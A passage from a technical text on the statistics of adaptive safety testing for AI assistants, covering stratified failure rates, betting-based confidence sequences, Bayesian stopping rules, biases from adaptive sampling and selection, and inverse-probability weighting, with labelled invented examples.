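With five strata, a 5% chance of error in each could add up to nearly 25%. The simplest remedy is to allow a 1% chance of error in each, which raises the threshold from 20 to 100. Two failures are then no longer enough to reject the 1% limit, but three in the first eight runs are. Showing that a stratum's failure rate is below 5% takes 112 runs without a failure.

The next table shows the results of applying both bets to each stratum of the running example and ending a stratum's testing when either bet reaches 100. The averages are approximate.

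**Invented example: runs needed for a verdict, with a threshold of 100**

| Stratum | True failure rate | Usual verdict | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Below 5% | 185 |
| 2 | 2% | Below 5% | 330 |
| 3 | 5% | Above 1% | 125 |
| 4 | 10% | Above 1% | 43 |
| 5 | 30% | Above 1% | 12 |
| Total | | | 695 |

The tester can expect to reach five verdicts in about 700 of the 1,000 runs. The second stratum takes longest because its rate lies between the two limits. About one time in five, testing there ends with the other verdict, "above 1%", which is also true. The number of runs it needs varies widely and can easily be double the average. If the budget runs out before a stratum has a verdict, the correct outcome to report is "undecided". Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses the same three outcomes to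 judge whether a model's answers to a single prompt contain false statements too often.

These guarantees still hold under adaptive allocation. Hait proves that a stratum's evidence remains valid when the tester chooses strata based on all earlier results, as long as the choice comes before the new result. The tester can therefore use a bandit algorithm to allocate runs and a confidence sequence in each stratum to decide when to stop. The plain average of the results when testing stops can still be biased.

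Betting can also be much faster than the bounds in the previous section. HDoC needed about 168 runs in the fifth stratum to confirm that its rate exceeds 8%. A bet on 30% against a limit of 8%, with the same threshold of 100, takes about 25 runs. HDoC is slower because its bound uses only the fact that results lie between 0 and 1, which allows for more variance than rare failures have, and because it does not assume a particular alternative. Confirming that the fourth stratum, at 10%, exceeds the limit is still impractical, since even a bet on exactly the right rate would take about 1,850 runs on average.

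In Hait's simulations with four strata, the choice of interval affected the length of testing more than the allocation did. Each simulated test compared two systems and stopped when it had established which was better. With intervals based only on the range of the results, a better allocation lowered the median number of comparisons from 9,180 to 7,980. Intervals that adapted to the observed variance lowered it to 4,520.

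### One guarantee or several

A tester who needs only the overall failure rate can avoid the stricter threshold. For each run, they draw the stratum at random according to the population weights, then treat all results as one stream. The average of this stream is the overall rate, so a single confidence sequence with a threshold of 20 is enough. A pooled sequence also works when the tester over-samples some strata, if they weight the results suitably.

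The alternative is to keep a confidence sequence for each stratum and take the weighted average of their lower ends and of their upper ends. This also gives a valid interval for the overall rate, but a wider one. Hait works out the difference for *J* strata with equal weights and equal variances. Each stratum gets *N*/*J* of the *N* runs, so its interval is √*J* times as wide as an interval from all *N* runs. Averaging the ends of these intervals gives an interval of the same width, because the calculation allows for the estimates for all strata being off in the same direction. Splitting the error probability among the strata widens the intervals further.

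With *J* equal strata, separate guarantees therefore widen the interval for the overall rate by a factor of at least √*J*, or at least 2.2 for five strata. Matching the pooled width takes at least *J* times as many runs. The same kind of approximation gives a somewhat smaller factor for the unequal strata in the running example, about 1.7 before splitting the error and a little over 2 after.

The best allocation also changes. Hait finds that if the width of each stratum's interval adapts to the stratum's variance, the combined interval is narrowest when the number of runs in each stratum is proportional to (*w*ₕσₕ)^(2/3). The five strata would then get about 420, 190, 190, 130 and 70 runs, a more even division than Neyman's 540, 163, 169, 93 and 35.

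Hait tested the difference on PromptEval, a public dataset of 15 language models' answers to questions from 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. Each simulated test compared the two best models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and stopped when the interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. The subjects were the strata, and Hait repeated the comparison with three sets of weights.

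**Median number of paired comparisons before stopping, from Hait's PromptEval replay**

| Weights | Separate sequences, equal allocation | Separate sequences, best allocation tried | One pooled sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subject equal | 32,485 | 30,385 | 305 |
| By number of questions | 33,085 | 23,985 | 305 |
| Science subjects doubled | 29,285 | 27,585 | 305 |

Allocating the comparisons well saved between 6% and 28%, and pooling saved about 99%. The last two columns differ by a factor of roughly 80 to 100, which is plausible given 57 strata and an error probability split among them. The test replayed existing answers from the dataset, and Hait chose the two models after seeing the full ranking. The separate sequences are a deliberately cautious comparison for anyone who wants only the overall result.

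Pooling provides no guarantees about individual strata. In the running example, a pooled stream of 305 runs would contain about three from the fifth stratum. Such a test could estimate the overall rate well but provide almost no information about people in crisis. Most safety tests will therefore need at least some separate guarantees.

Population weights are often uncertain, but a tester who names several plausible sets of weights beforehand can use one stream of runs for all of them, which takes fewer runs than a separate sequence for each. In the replay, showing that the same model was better under all three sets took a median of 285 comparisons, against 185 to 205 for a single set. Hait did not have to split the error probability among the sets to show this. If the model is not better under one of the sets, the test can wrongly conclude that it is better under all three only by making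 an error on that set, and the chance of that error is already at most 5%. Reporting a separate interval for each set gives a stronger guarantee and took 445 comparisons.

### Combining evidence across strata

Hait reports that Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) found a more efficient way to test the overall rate while keeping the strata. For example, if two strata are equally large, the claim that the overall failure rate is 2% allows stratum rates of 2% and 2%, 1% and 3%, or any other pair that averages 2%. For each pair, the tester bets against both rates and multiplies the winnings. Winnings of 4 in one stratum and 5 in the other multiply to 20, which is enough to rule out that pair, although neither stratum would be conclusive alone. The tester rejects the claim once every possible pair has been ruled out. Hait did not include this method in the replay, so the 99% saving does not show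 how it compares with pooling.

If a regulator asks only whether any stratum exceeds a limit, all strata can share one stake. Sandoval and colleagues prove that the tester may use all past results to choose the next stratum and carry winnings from one stratum to the next. If every stratum complies, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the threshold remains 20 however many strata there are. In the running example, two failures in the first seven runs would be enough to reject the claim that all five strata are at or below 1%, even if the failures came from different strata. The tester would then conclude that at least one stratum exceeds the limit, but would not know which.

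How soon testing can stop depends on which strata the tester bets on. With the same bet as before, testing only the fifth stratum would take about eight runs on average. Rotating through all five would take about 30, because bets on the safer strata lose some of the money won on the dangerous ones. Since the tester does not know where to bet, Sandoval and colleagues' algorithm, SPRUCE, estimates how fast the evidence could grow in each stratum and adds a bonus for uncertainty, much like an upper-confidence-bound rule. They prove that its average time to rejection approaches the best possible as the accepted error probability goes to zero. That result concerns very strict tests, so it does not establish how well the algorithm would do in a test of 30 runs.

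Choosing test questions adaptively can also make evidence accumulate more slowly. Hsu and Shekhar measure a new model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using the records of earlier models to predict which questions it will get right. One of their rules picks the questions expected to shrink the interval for that accuracy fastest, but in their experiments on synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better.

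Hsu and Shekhar attribute slow stopping to inaccurate prediction and to selection rules that give some questions very small probabilities. Such questions have large weights, so the bets must be small enough that no weight can bankrupt the tester. If the least likely question has a tenth of its uniform probability, the largest bet their formula allows against a rate that is too low is less than a fifth of the bet allowed under uniform selection. A minimum selection probability therefore limits the weights and makes testing stop sooner.

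### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Many evaluations require only a sufficiently precise score and have no limit to test the score against. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for such evaluations. It repeatedly calculates a *credible interval*, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. It applies this rule to single test items, which would otherwise be repeated a fixed number of times, and to whole groups of items. A second rule stops testing when more runs barely narrow the interval.

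Pilditch tried the package on nine combinations of a scoring method and a level of performance. Each combination had about 200 items with ten runs per item, or about 2,000 runs. The package completed every run but recorded where it would have stopped if it only needed a 97% interval five percentage points wide. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, 81% on average. For pass-or-fail scores, the range was 59% to 84%. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores from all the runs by an average of 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

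Pilditch replayed the tests in 15 random orders, and the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run score in all 90 replays that used pass-or-fail or continuous scores. This shows that stopping early changed little compared with finishing the same test. But the full-run score is itself an estimate, and it includes the runs made before stopping.

In a separate simulation with known true rates, the model's nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%. The simulated tests had fixed sizes, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall. Intervals from this model can therefore be too narrow even without early stopping.

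This kind of rule can stop testing too early when failures are rare. An interval five points wide is useful around a score of 50% but too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 1%. When estimated performance is below 1%, the package therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it. Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data in which 0.65% of runs succeeded. The safeguard extended testing from 120 runs to 910 and changed the estimate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

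A safety tester should check two settings before relying on the safeguard. The first is which outcome counts as a success. The safeguard adds runs when successes are rare, because Pilditch had tests of a model's abilities in mind. A safety tester therefore has to enter failures as "successes". Otherwise, a system that fails 1% of the time scores 99% and gets no extra runs. The second setting is the rate below which the safeguard switches on. The experiment used 10%, but the package's default is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it under the default.

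### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Pilditch justifies the method with the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever rule ended the test. Bayes' theorem combines a *prior*, the distribution of plausible failure rates before testing, with the probability of the observed results. The tester's reason for stopping does not affect the calculation, as long as that reason depended only on those results.

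Suppose a tester has seen one failure in 93 runs, and it came in the last run. If the plan was to make 93 runs, the chance of a result at least this good from a stratum that fails 5% of the time is 5.0%. If the plan was to stop at the first failure, the chance is 0.9%. The ordinary test thus gives very different answers for identical data. Under either plan, a Bayesian tester whose prior treats all failure rates as equally likely gets a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%. Defenders of the principle find it absurd that the strength of the evidence should depend on the tester's private intentions.

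The opposing argument concerns how often a method errs for one particular system. In the first stratum, where the true rate is 1%, suppose again that a tester stops as soon as a 95% credible interval lies above 1%. With the common weak prior Beta(½, ½), the lower end of this interval is always at least as high as that of the exact interval used earlier. A single failure within the first ten runs is enough to put the lower end above 1%. By a rough calculation, the tester will raise a false alarm within 1,000 runs in about 23% of tests, compared with 13% for the exact interval.

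Both arguments are correct because they concern different guarantees. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over many strata whose true rates follow the prior. Of the strata that the tester flags as having at least a 97.5% probability of exceeding the limit, at least 97.5% do exceed it, whatever the stopping rule. A confidence sequence's guarantee holds for every possible true rate, including this system's. A developer who knows how similar systems have behaved may reasonably prefer the Bayesian guarantee, but a regulator who receives a report on one system, from a company that chose both the prior and when to stop, has better reason to ask for a confidence sequence.

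If a bet is spread evenly over all failure rates, its winnings against a particular rate equal the *Bayes factor*, which connects the betting and Bayesian approaches. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. A tester who stops when it reaches 20 therefore has both a Bayesian result and a guarantee that the chance of wrongly rejecting that rate is at most 5%.

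Pilditch adds that the principle applies strictly only to a fixed prior, but the package's prior for single items changes with the data. He argues that that prior's influence fades as runs accumulate, and that the more important decisions, about whole groups of items, use a fixed prior.

The second qualification is that the method assumes the items in a group are interchangeable and come up in random order. Pilditch warns that choosing items adaptively may undermine the method's stopping decisions. A bandit algorithm that only chooses among strata can meet this assumption if each stratum is its own group and the tester draws cases at random within it. A surrogate that picks the cases most likely to fail within a stratum violates the assumption, because the early runs then come from the riskiest cases. The interval could become narrow around a failure rate that is far too high.

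## What does adaptive testing do to the failure rates reported afterwards?

Adaptive testing can make a system's reported failure rate too high or too low, depending on how the tester chose where to test, when to stop and what to report. The table lists four distortions, and population weights correct only the first.

**Four ways to misreport a failure rate**

| What the tester does | True rate | Average reported rate | Direction |
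|---|---|---|---|
| Pools equal numbers of runs from the five strata of the running example | 2.2% overall | 9.6% | Too high |
| Runs a stratum once, and again only if the first run fails | 30% | 19.5% | Too low |
| Runs a stratum until the first failure | 30% | 51.6% | Too high |
| Runs five equally risky strata 40 times each and reports the worst-looking one | 5% | 9.2% | Too high |

### Pooling runs from different strata

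Splitting the 1,000 runs equally produces about 96 failures, a pooled rate of 9.6%. This differs from the overall rate among users because the fifth stratum gets 20% of the runs but contains only 1% of users. Thompson sampling widens the gap, finding about 266 failures in the same assistant, or 26.6%. The pooled rate is too high whenever the tester concentrates runs on the riskier strata, and too low if they test those strata less than their share of users would warrant.

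Pooled failure rates can make a safer version look worse. Suppose a developer halves the failure rate in every stratum, which lowers the overall rate from 2.2% to 1.1%. If they tested the old version in proportion to each stratum's weight and the new one equally across strata, the pooled rate would rise from 2.2% to 4.8%.

The stratified estimator removes this error. But if earlier results influenced the number of runs, the rates within the strata can also be wrong, and weighting the strata correctly does not fix that.

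### Early results that nobody corrects

Suppose a stratum has a true failure rate of 30%, and a tester runs it once, then again only if the first run fails. In 70% of tests, the only run passes and the observed rate is 0%. In 21%, the first run fails and the second passes, so the observed rate is 50%. In 9%, both runs fail and the observed rate is 100%. The average observed rate is 0.21 × 50% + 0.09 × 100%, or 19.5%. For a true rate *p*, the average observed rate is *p*(1 + *p*)/2.

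Adaptive testing tends to make reported failure rates too low. A stratum that looks dangerous by chance gets more runs, which tend to bring its observed rate closer to the true rate, but one that looks safe by chance gets no more runs, so its observed rate stays too low.

No single run is biased here. Over many such tests, there are 0.39 failures and 1.3 runs per test on average, and 0.39/1.3 is exactly 30%. The error arises because the tests with fewer runs are also the ones with lower observed rates. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) give the general formula in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*:

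bias of p̂ₕ = −Cov(p̂ₕ, *n*ₕ)/E(*n*ₕ)

The bias in a stratum's observed failure rate is the negative of the covariance between that rate and the stratum's number of runs, divided by the average number of runs. Here the covariance is 0.1365 and the average is 1.3, so the bias is −10.5 percentage points. The observed rate is too low on average when high observed rates go together with many runs, and too high when they go together with few.

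A tester who applied the same rule to all five strata of the running example and then used the population weights correctly would report an average of 1.2% instead of 2.2%.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that many bandit algorithms share this problem. Their result requires two conditions. The first, Exploit, is that if the algorithm would pick a stratum at some observed failure rate, it would also pick it at a higher one, given the same number of runs and all else being equal. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, is that when the algorithm does not pick a stratum, that stratum's results do not influence which other stratum it picks.

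When both conditions hold, every stratum's observed failure rate is below its true rate on average after any total number of runs fixed in advance, except in a stratum whose number of runs does not depend on its own results. Greedy rules, a common upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling in its usual forms meet both conditions. With only two strata, the Exploit condition alone gives this result.

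Adaptive safety testing treats each failure as a reward, so the "negative bias" in the paper's title means that groups of users look safer than they are.

Nie and colleagues work out a small case exactly, and it fits the two riskiest strata of the running example. Suppose the tester runs the fourth and fifth strata once each, then gives a third run to the one with the higher observed failure rate, or to the fifth if they tie. The fifth stratum's observed rate then averages 29.0%, close to the true 30%, while the fourth's averages 6.9% instead of 10%. The third run goes to the fourth only if the fourth fails its first run and the fifth passes, which is rare. If the fourth passes its first run, it never gets another, so its observed rate stays at zero.

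In simulations with two or five arms and between 8 and 40 draws, Nie and colleagues found biases of 0.25 to 0.37 times the standard deviation of a single result. When a rule chose an arm at random in a tenth of its steps, its bias almost disappeared in long tests. A purely greedy rule still had a bias of about 0.2 after 1,000 draws, because it never returned to some of the arms it had abandoned.

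A minimum number of runs helps most where failures are common. Suppose a tester plans 200 runs per stratum but abandons any stratum whose first ten runs all pass. The fourth stratum's average observed rate is then 6.7% instead of its true rate of 10%. If the tester abandons a stratum only when its first 60 runs all pass, that average is almost exactly 10%. But in the first stratum, where the true rate is 1%, the first 60 runs all pass more than half the time, and the average observed rate is only 0.6%. That stratum contains 70% of users, so its error affects the overall estimate most.

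### How large the bias is under a bandit algorithm

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the bias for upper-confidence-bound rules. In these rules, the bonus for uncertainty is *f*/√*n*ₕ, where *f* sets its size. Each run shrinks the bonus of the stratum with the highest score, so the scores stay roughly equal. If a stratum's observed rate is too high by a small amount *x*, it needs about 2*xn*ₕ√*n*ₕ/*f* extra runs before its score comes back down to the others. Putting this into the covariance formula gives a bias of about

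−2σₕ²/(*f*√*n*ₕ)

for every stratum that is safer than the worst one. If one stratum is clearly the worst, its own bias is much smaller, because it gets most of the runs whatever happens.

In the running example, *f* is √(ln 1,000/2), or 1.86. The next table applies the formula to the numbers of runs the rule assigned in the section on steering. The last column is approximate because the formula holds in the limit of very long tests.

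**Invented example: observed rates under an upper-confidence-bound rule with 1,000 runs**

| Stratum | Runs | True failure rate | Average observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 29 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 35 | 5% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50 | 10% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 858 | 30% | 30.0% |
| Weighted average | | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Pooling these runs would give a failure rate of about 26.5%. Population weights lower that to 1.9%, leaving a bias of 0.3 points below the true rate. In a single test, this bias is a smaller problem than the standard error of about 1.4 points, which is so large because the first stratum has only 28 runs. But averaging the results of many such tests reduces the chance error and not the bias.

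A larger bonus reduces the bias, but testing then finds fewer failures. The ratio of the bias to a stratum's standard error is proportional to 1/*f*, and the number of runs in the safer strata grows with *f*². Halving that ratio therefore takes about four times as many runs in those strata.

The bias matters most for statistical tests when several strata tie for the worst. The rule then keeps switching between them in response to random variation in the results, and the bias shrinks very slowly compared with the standard error. In an example from Wang and colleagues with three tied arms and normally distributed results, a one-sided 5% test of whether an arm's mean lies below a given value produces a false positive 6.8% of the time after 1,000 runs and 6.6% after 10,000.

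In a safety test, this error means certifying a stratum as below a limit when its true rate is at the limit. The opposite test, which looks for strata above the limit, raises false alarms in only about 3.2% of cases. The two deviations nearly cancel in an ordinary two-sided interval, so the interval still contains the true rate about as often as it should, but when it misses, it is more often too low than too high.

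The example uses results with a standard deviation of 0.99. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail results can't exceed 0.5, which would halve the distortion if the formula also held for them, but the proof covers only normal distributions. The theory doesn't cover Thompson sampling either, so its bias could be larger or smaller.

### Stopping at a failure

Shin and colleagues use a simple stopping rule to show that adaptive testing can also push rates upwards. A tester runs a stratum until the first failure and reports one failure divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is *p*, the average reported rate is

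*p* ln(1/*p*)/(1 − *p*)

If each test stops at the first failure, a true failure rate of 30% gives an average observed rate of 51.6%. Of these tests, 30% end after one run with an observed rate of 100%, and another 21% end after two runs with a rate of 50%. The asymmetry is the reverse of the earlier one, because an early failure ends the test before later passes can lower the observed rate, whereas a series of passes leads to more runs.

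The relative error is larger for rare failures. A stratum that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 4.7% of the time on average. If the tester applied this rule to every stratum in the running example, the weighted average would be 7.6% instead of 2.2%.

Many other stopping rules also bias the observed average. Shin and colleagues cite a 1968 result by Starr and Woodroofe that stopping when the average first exceeds a preset boundary biases it upwards, whatever the boundary's shape. Stopping when a stratum looks safe biases its reported failure rate downwards. If the true failure rate is 30%, for example, a tester who stops at the first pass will report 16.8% on average.

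The betting tests in the previous section do not prevent this bias. A tester who flags a stratum after two failures in seven runs has good evidence that the stratum's failure rate exceeds 1%, but should not report that rate as 29%.

Adaptive testing can bias the results of two systems being compared in opposite directions. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that alternates between two arms and stops early if the first looks clearly better. The first arm's average came out too high and the second's too low, even when the two were equally good. A safety tester who stops as soon as one of two assistants looks clearly worse will therefore exaggerate the difference.

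### Reporting the worst-looking stratum

The fourth distortion occurs even without adaptive sampling or stopping. Suppose five strata all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the tester runs each 40 times. Each stratum's observed rate is correct on average, but the highest of the five averages about 9.2% because the tester picks whichever stratum had the most failures by chance. The lowest averages about 1.5%. A report on the extremes would typically show a sixfold difference between groups with the same true rate. In slightly more than half of such tests, at least one stratum has an observed rate of 10% or more, above the regulator's limit of 8%.

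The error grows with the number of strata the tester compares. With 20 strata instead of five, the highest observed rate averages about 12.3%. More runs per stratum reduce the error, and it nearly vanishes when one stratum is much worse than the rest. In the running example with 200 runs per stratum, the fifth stratum is almost certain to have the highest observed rate, so choosing it for that reason adds little upward bias to its reported rate.

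Adaptive testing can bias the reported failure rate up or down, depending on what the tester selects for. Suppose a developer tests five versions of an assistant on 1,000 random users each and releases the version with the lowest observed failure rate. If all five versions truly fail 2.2% of the time, the observed rate for the released version will average about 1.7%.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing together

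Shin and colleagues explain all three within-stratum effects with one thought experiment. Imagine that every stratum has a list of results written down before testing begins, and the tester reveals the next entry each time they run that stratum. Now change one entry from a pass to a failure and see what happens to this ratio:

(1 if the tester reports this stratum, otherwise 0) / (number of runs in this stratum)

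On average, the reported rate is too low if such a change can only lower the ratio, and too high if it can only raise it.

An algorithm that steers towards failures gives a stratum more runs when one of its results is a failure instead of a pass, which biases the stratum's reported failure rate downwards. A rule that stops on failures biases the rate upwards, because a failure ends the test sooner and leaves fewer runs. Reporting the worst-looking stratum also biases the rate upwards, because a failure makes a stratum more likely to be reported. Shin and colleagues call these rules optimistic sampling, optimistic stopping and optimistic choosing. The direction of the bias is certain when only one of sampling, stopping and choosing depends on the results.

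Adaptive data are therefore not always biased downwards. The theorem by Nie and colleagues applies when the stratum and the number of runs are both fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues consider that paper's title misleading for practitioners, who usually look at the arm that did best. Nie and colleagues do note that the best-looking arm's average is likely to be too high in any given test.

After adaptive testing, each group's observed failure rate can be too low on average even when the highest observed rate is too high on average. For example, two groups each have a true failure rate of 30%. The tester tests each group once, then gives a third test to the group with the higher observed rate, or to the first group if they tie. The observed rate averages 26.9% for the first group and 22.7% for the second, but the higher of the two averages 43.7%.

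When sampling, stopping and choosing all depend on the results, the biases they cause can offset each other, and the direction of the overall bias may be hard to predict. Shin and colleagues proved that lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm, always produces an upward bias in the average of the arm it names. The algorithm samples by an upper-confidence-bound rule, stops when one arm has received many more runs than all the others together, and names that arm. A tester using it to find the worst stratum would thus overstate how bad that stratum is. Whether other best-arm algorithms do the same was an open question in 2019.

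Adaptive sampling alone can push an observed rate upwards if the algorithm does not steer towards failures. APT, the rule for listing strata above a limit, violates the Exploit condition because it moves away from a stratum whose observed rate is far above the limit. In the running example, the fifth stratum fails its first run 30% of the time. Its score is then 0.92, well above the roughly 0.49 that the other strata reach by the end of 1,000 runs, so APT is unlikely to test it again and its observed rate stays at 100%. These cases alone contribute about 30 points to the average observed rate, which already matches the true rate of 30%, and the remaining cases add more. APT would correctly list the stratum as above the limit, but its reported rate would be far too high.

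### The winner's curse in published scores

Economists call the upward bias of a selected winner the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. Two studies from 2026 measured this bias in language-model evaluation. Both concern accuracy rather than safety, and in both, people report the highest score.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 14 public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, 5,000 times and ranked all entries on each sample. They calculated how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark, averaged these differences, and scaled the average down because the full benchmark has more tasks. The result was 0.90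 percentage points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

That is a small correction to the score but a large one compared with the differences between leading models. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

**Estimated excess in the top score on five of the benchmarks examined by Xu and colleagues**

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Excess (percentage points) |
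|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 |

The excess was more than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. It tends to be largest on benchmarks with few tasks. In theory, when several models are equally good, it takes about four times as many tasks to halve the excess.

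Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half at random 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. These errors are larger than for the full benchmarks because each ranking used only half the tasks. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers knew the true scores, the winner's score was too high by an average of 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 after. The 0.90-point figure for the real leaderboard may therefore be somewhat too low.

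Developers often try many prompts for a model, keep the best and report its score on the same questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of adaptive search in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using 11 open-weight models and the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They tested two search methods, random search and the prompt optimiser DSPy, at four search budgets, which gave 44 comparisons for each combination of subject and method.

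**Average excess over the reference score in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in percentage points**

| Subject and search method | Best prompt, scored on the same questions | Best prompt, scored on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 |

The middle column overstates the winner's curse. The reference score comes from the researchers' own reporting method, which gives weight to every shortlisted prompt. With the setting they used, a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A prompt that is truly better than average will exceed it even without luck.

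The last column helps separate the two effects. For it, the researchers repeatedly chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, so luck in the selection could not raise its score. Most of the excess remained for random search, which suggests that those prompts really were better than the shortlist average. The two columns differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows. This is a rough upper limit for the average effect of reusing the questions, because choosing on only half of them also picks a slightly worse prompt.

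An overestimate of less than a point can still change a decision when the gain from a new prompt is just as small. The same error arises when a safety tester tries many prompts on one stratum, picks the one with the highest failure rate, and reports that rate from the same runs. The reported rate will be too high on average, even if the prompt really is worse than the others.

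## How can a trustworthy failure rate be recovered?

Population weights correct the pooled failure rate for uneven sampling across strata, but the averages within strata are still biased because early results influenced which strata were tested later. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects both errors, provided that the tester chose the stratum for each run at random and recorded the probability of that choice before the run. LURE, the correction for active testing, is a version of this method for cases drawn from a finite pool.

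### Weighting each result

Let π be the rule's probability of choosing a run's stratum when it made the choice, and *w* that stratum's population weight. The tester counts a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, multiplies each result by *w*/π, sums the products and divides by the total number of runs, *n*. If the rule samples a stratum at twice its population share, each run from that stratum therefore counts half.

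The proof that this is right on average takes two lines. Given everything that happened before a run, the expected value of its weighted result is

π₁(*w*₁/π₁)*p*₁ + … + πₖ(*w*ₖ/πₖ)*p*ₖ = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ = *p*

This equals *p* whatever the earlier results were, so the average of *n* weighted results also has the expected value *p*.

The probabilities cancel, so the tester can change them after every run without biasing the estimate. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, attribute this to dividing by *n*, the total number of runs, which is fixed. A stratum's plain average can be biased because it divides by that stratum's own number of runs, which depends on the results. To estimate one stratum's rate without bias, the tester multiplies each result from that stratum by 1/π, adds them up and divides by *n*.

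Suppose again that a tester runs a stratum with a true failure rate of 30% once, and always runs it a second time after a failure. After a pass, the tester now runs it again with a probability of 10%, instead of never. The weighted estimate divides the second result by the probability of making the second run, adds the first result, and halves the sum. If there was no second run, its result counts as zero.

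**Invented example: one stratum with a true failure rate of 30%**

| First run | Second run | Chance | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Fails | Passes | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes | Fails | 2.1% | 50% | 500% |
| Passes | Passes | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Passes | None | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 20.6% | 30.0% |

The weighted estimate is right on average, but only because a rare result of 500% balances the many zeros. Its standard deviation is 76 percentage points, compared with 32 for two runs planned in advance.

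### Why every stratum needs a chance

An upper-confidence-bound rule always picks the stratum with the highest score, so that stratum has a selection probability of 1. The others have a probability of 0 and drop out of the sum in the proof. When the rule picks the fifth stratum of the running example, the expected weighted result is 0.01 × 30%, or 0.3%, instead of 2.2%, and no weight can recover the missing 1.9 percentage points.

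Wang and colleagues suggest a different correction for such rules, based on their formula for the bias. In the running example, it would add back the 0.3 points missing from the weighted average of the observed rates. The formula holds only in the limit of long tests, and the tester has to put estimates into it. Hadad and colleagues mention another option, replacing the missing probabilities with estimates, such as how often the rule has chosen each stratum so far. They warn that it does not guarantee approximately normal estimates.

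A safer approach is to give every stratum a minimum probability from the start. Thompson sampling already chooses at random, but its probabilities may be hard to calculate, as Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. A tester can instead simulate the draws a few thousand times, take the share of simulations that each stratum wins, raise any share below the minimum, and rescale the shares to sum to one. If the tester then picks the stratum with exactly these probabilities, the recorded probabilities are correct even if the simulation was rough.

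### The price of a small probability

A failure in stratum *h* contributes *w*ₕ/πₕ to the sum and occurs with probability πₕ*p*ₕ. Its expected square is therefore *w*ₕ²*p*ₕ/πₕ. If the probabilities stay the same throughout the test, the variance of the estimate is

(*w*₁²*p*₁/π₁ + … + *w*ₖ²*p*ₖ/πₖ − *p*²)/*n*

which is Hait's general formula applied to passes and failures. A small πₕ does the most damage in a large stratum, because the weight enters as a square.

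The next table applies the formula to 1,000 runs. It assumes the rule has already identified the fifth stratum and assigns it every run not needed to meet the minimum probabilities.

**Invented example: what a minimum probability costs and saves**

| Selection probabilities | Expected failures | Largest weight | Standard error of the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population weight | 22 | 1 | 0.46 |
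| 20% for every stratum | 96 | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| At least 10% for every stratum | 198 | 7 | 0.77 |
| At least 5% for every stratum | 249 | 14 | 1.09 |
| At least 1% for every stratum | 290 | 70 | 2.45 |
| A fifth of the runs by population weight, the rest to stratum 5 | 244 | 5 | 0.97 |

With a minimum of 1%, the standard error is larger than the true rate of 2.2%, and a single failure in the first stratum raises the estimate by seven percentage points. The design in the last row produces nearly as many failures as the 5% minimum, with a smaller standard error. Its minimum probabilities are proportional to the population weights, so no result can count more than five times.

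### Adding a prediction

The *augmented estimator* reduces the variance with a prediction *m*ₕ of each stratum's failure rate, made before the run. For a run in stratum *h*, the tester records

(*w*₁*m*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ) + (*w*ₕ/πₕ)(result − *m*ₕ)

The first bracket is the predicted overall rate. The second part corrects it using the difference between the result and the prediction, so only this difference gets the large weight. On average, the correction offsets any error in the prediction, so the estimate remains unbiased. Hadad and colleagues used each arm's plain average up to that point as the prediction.

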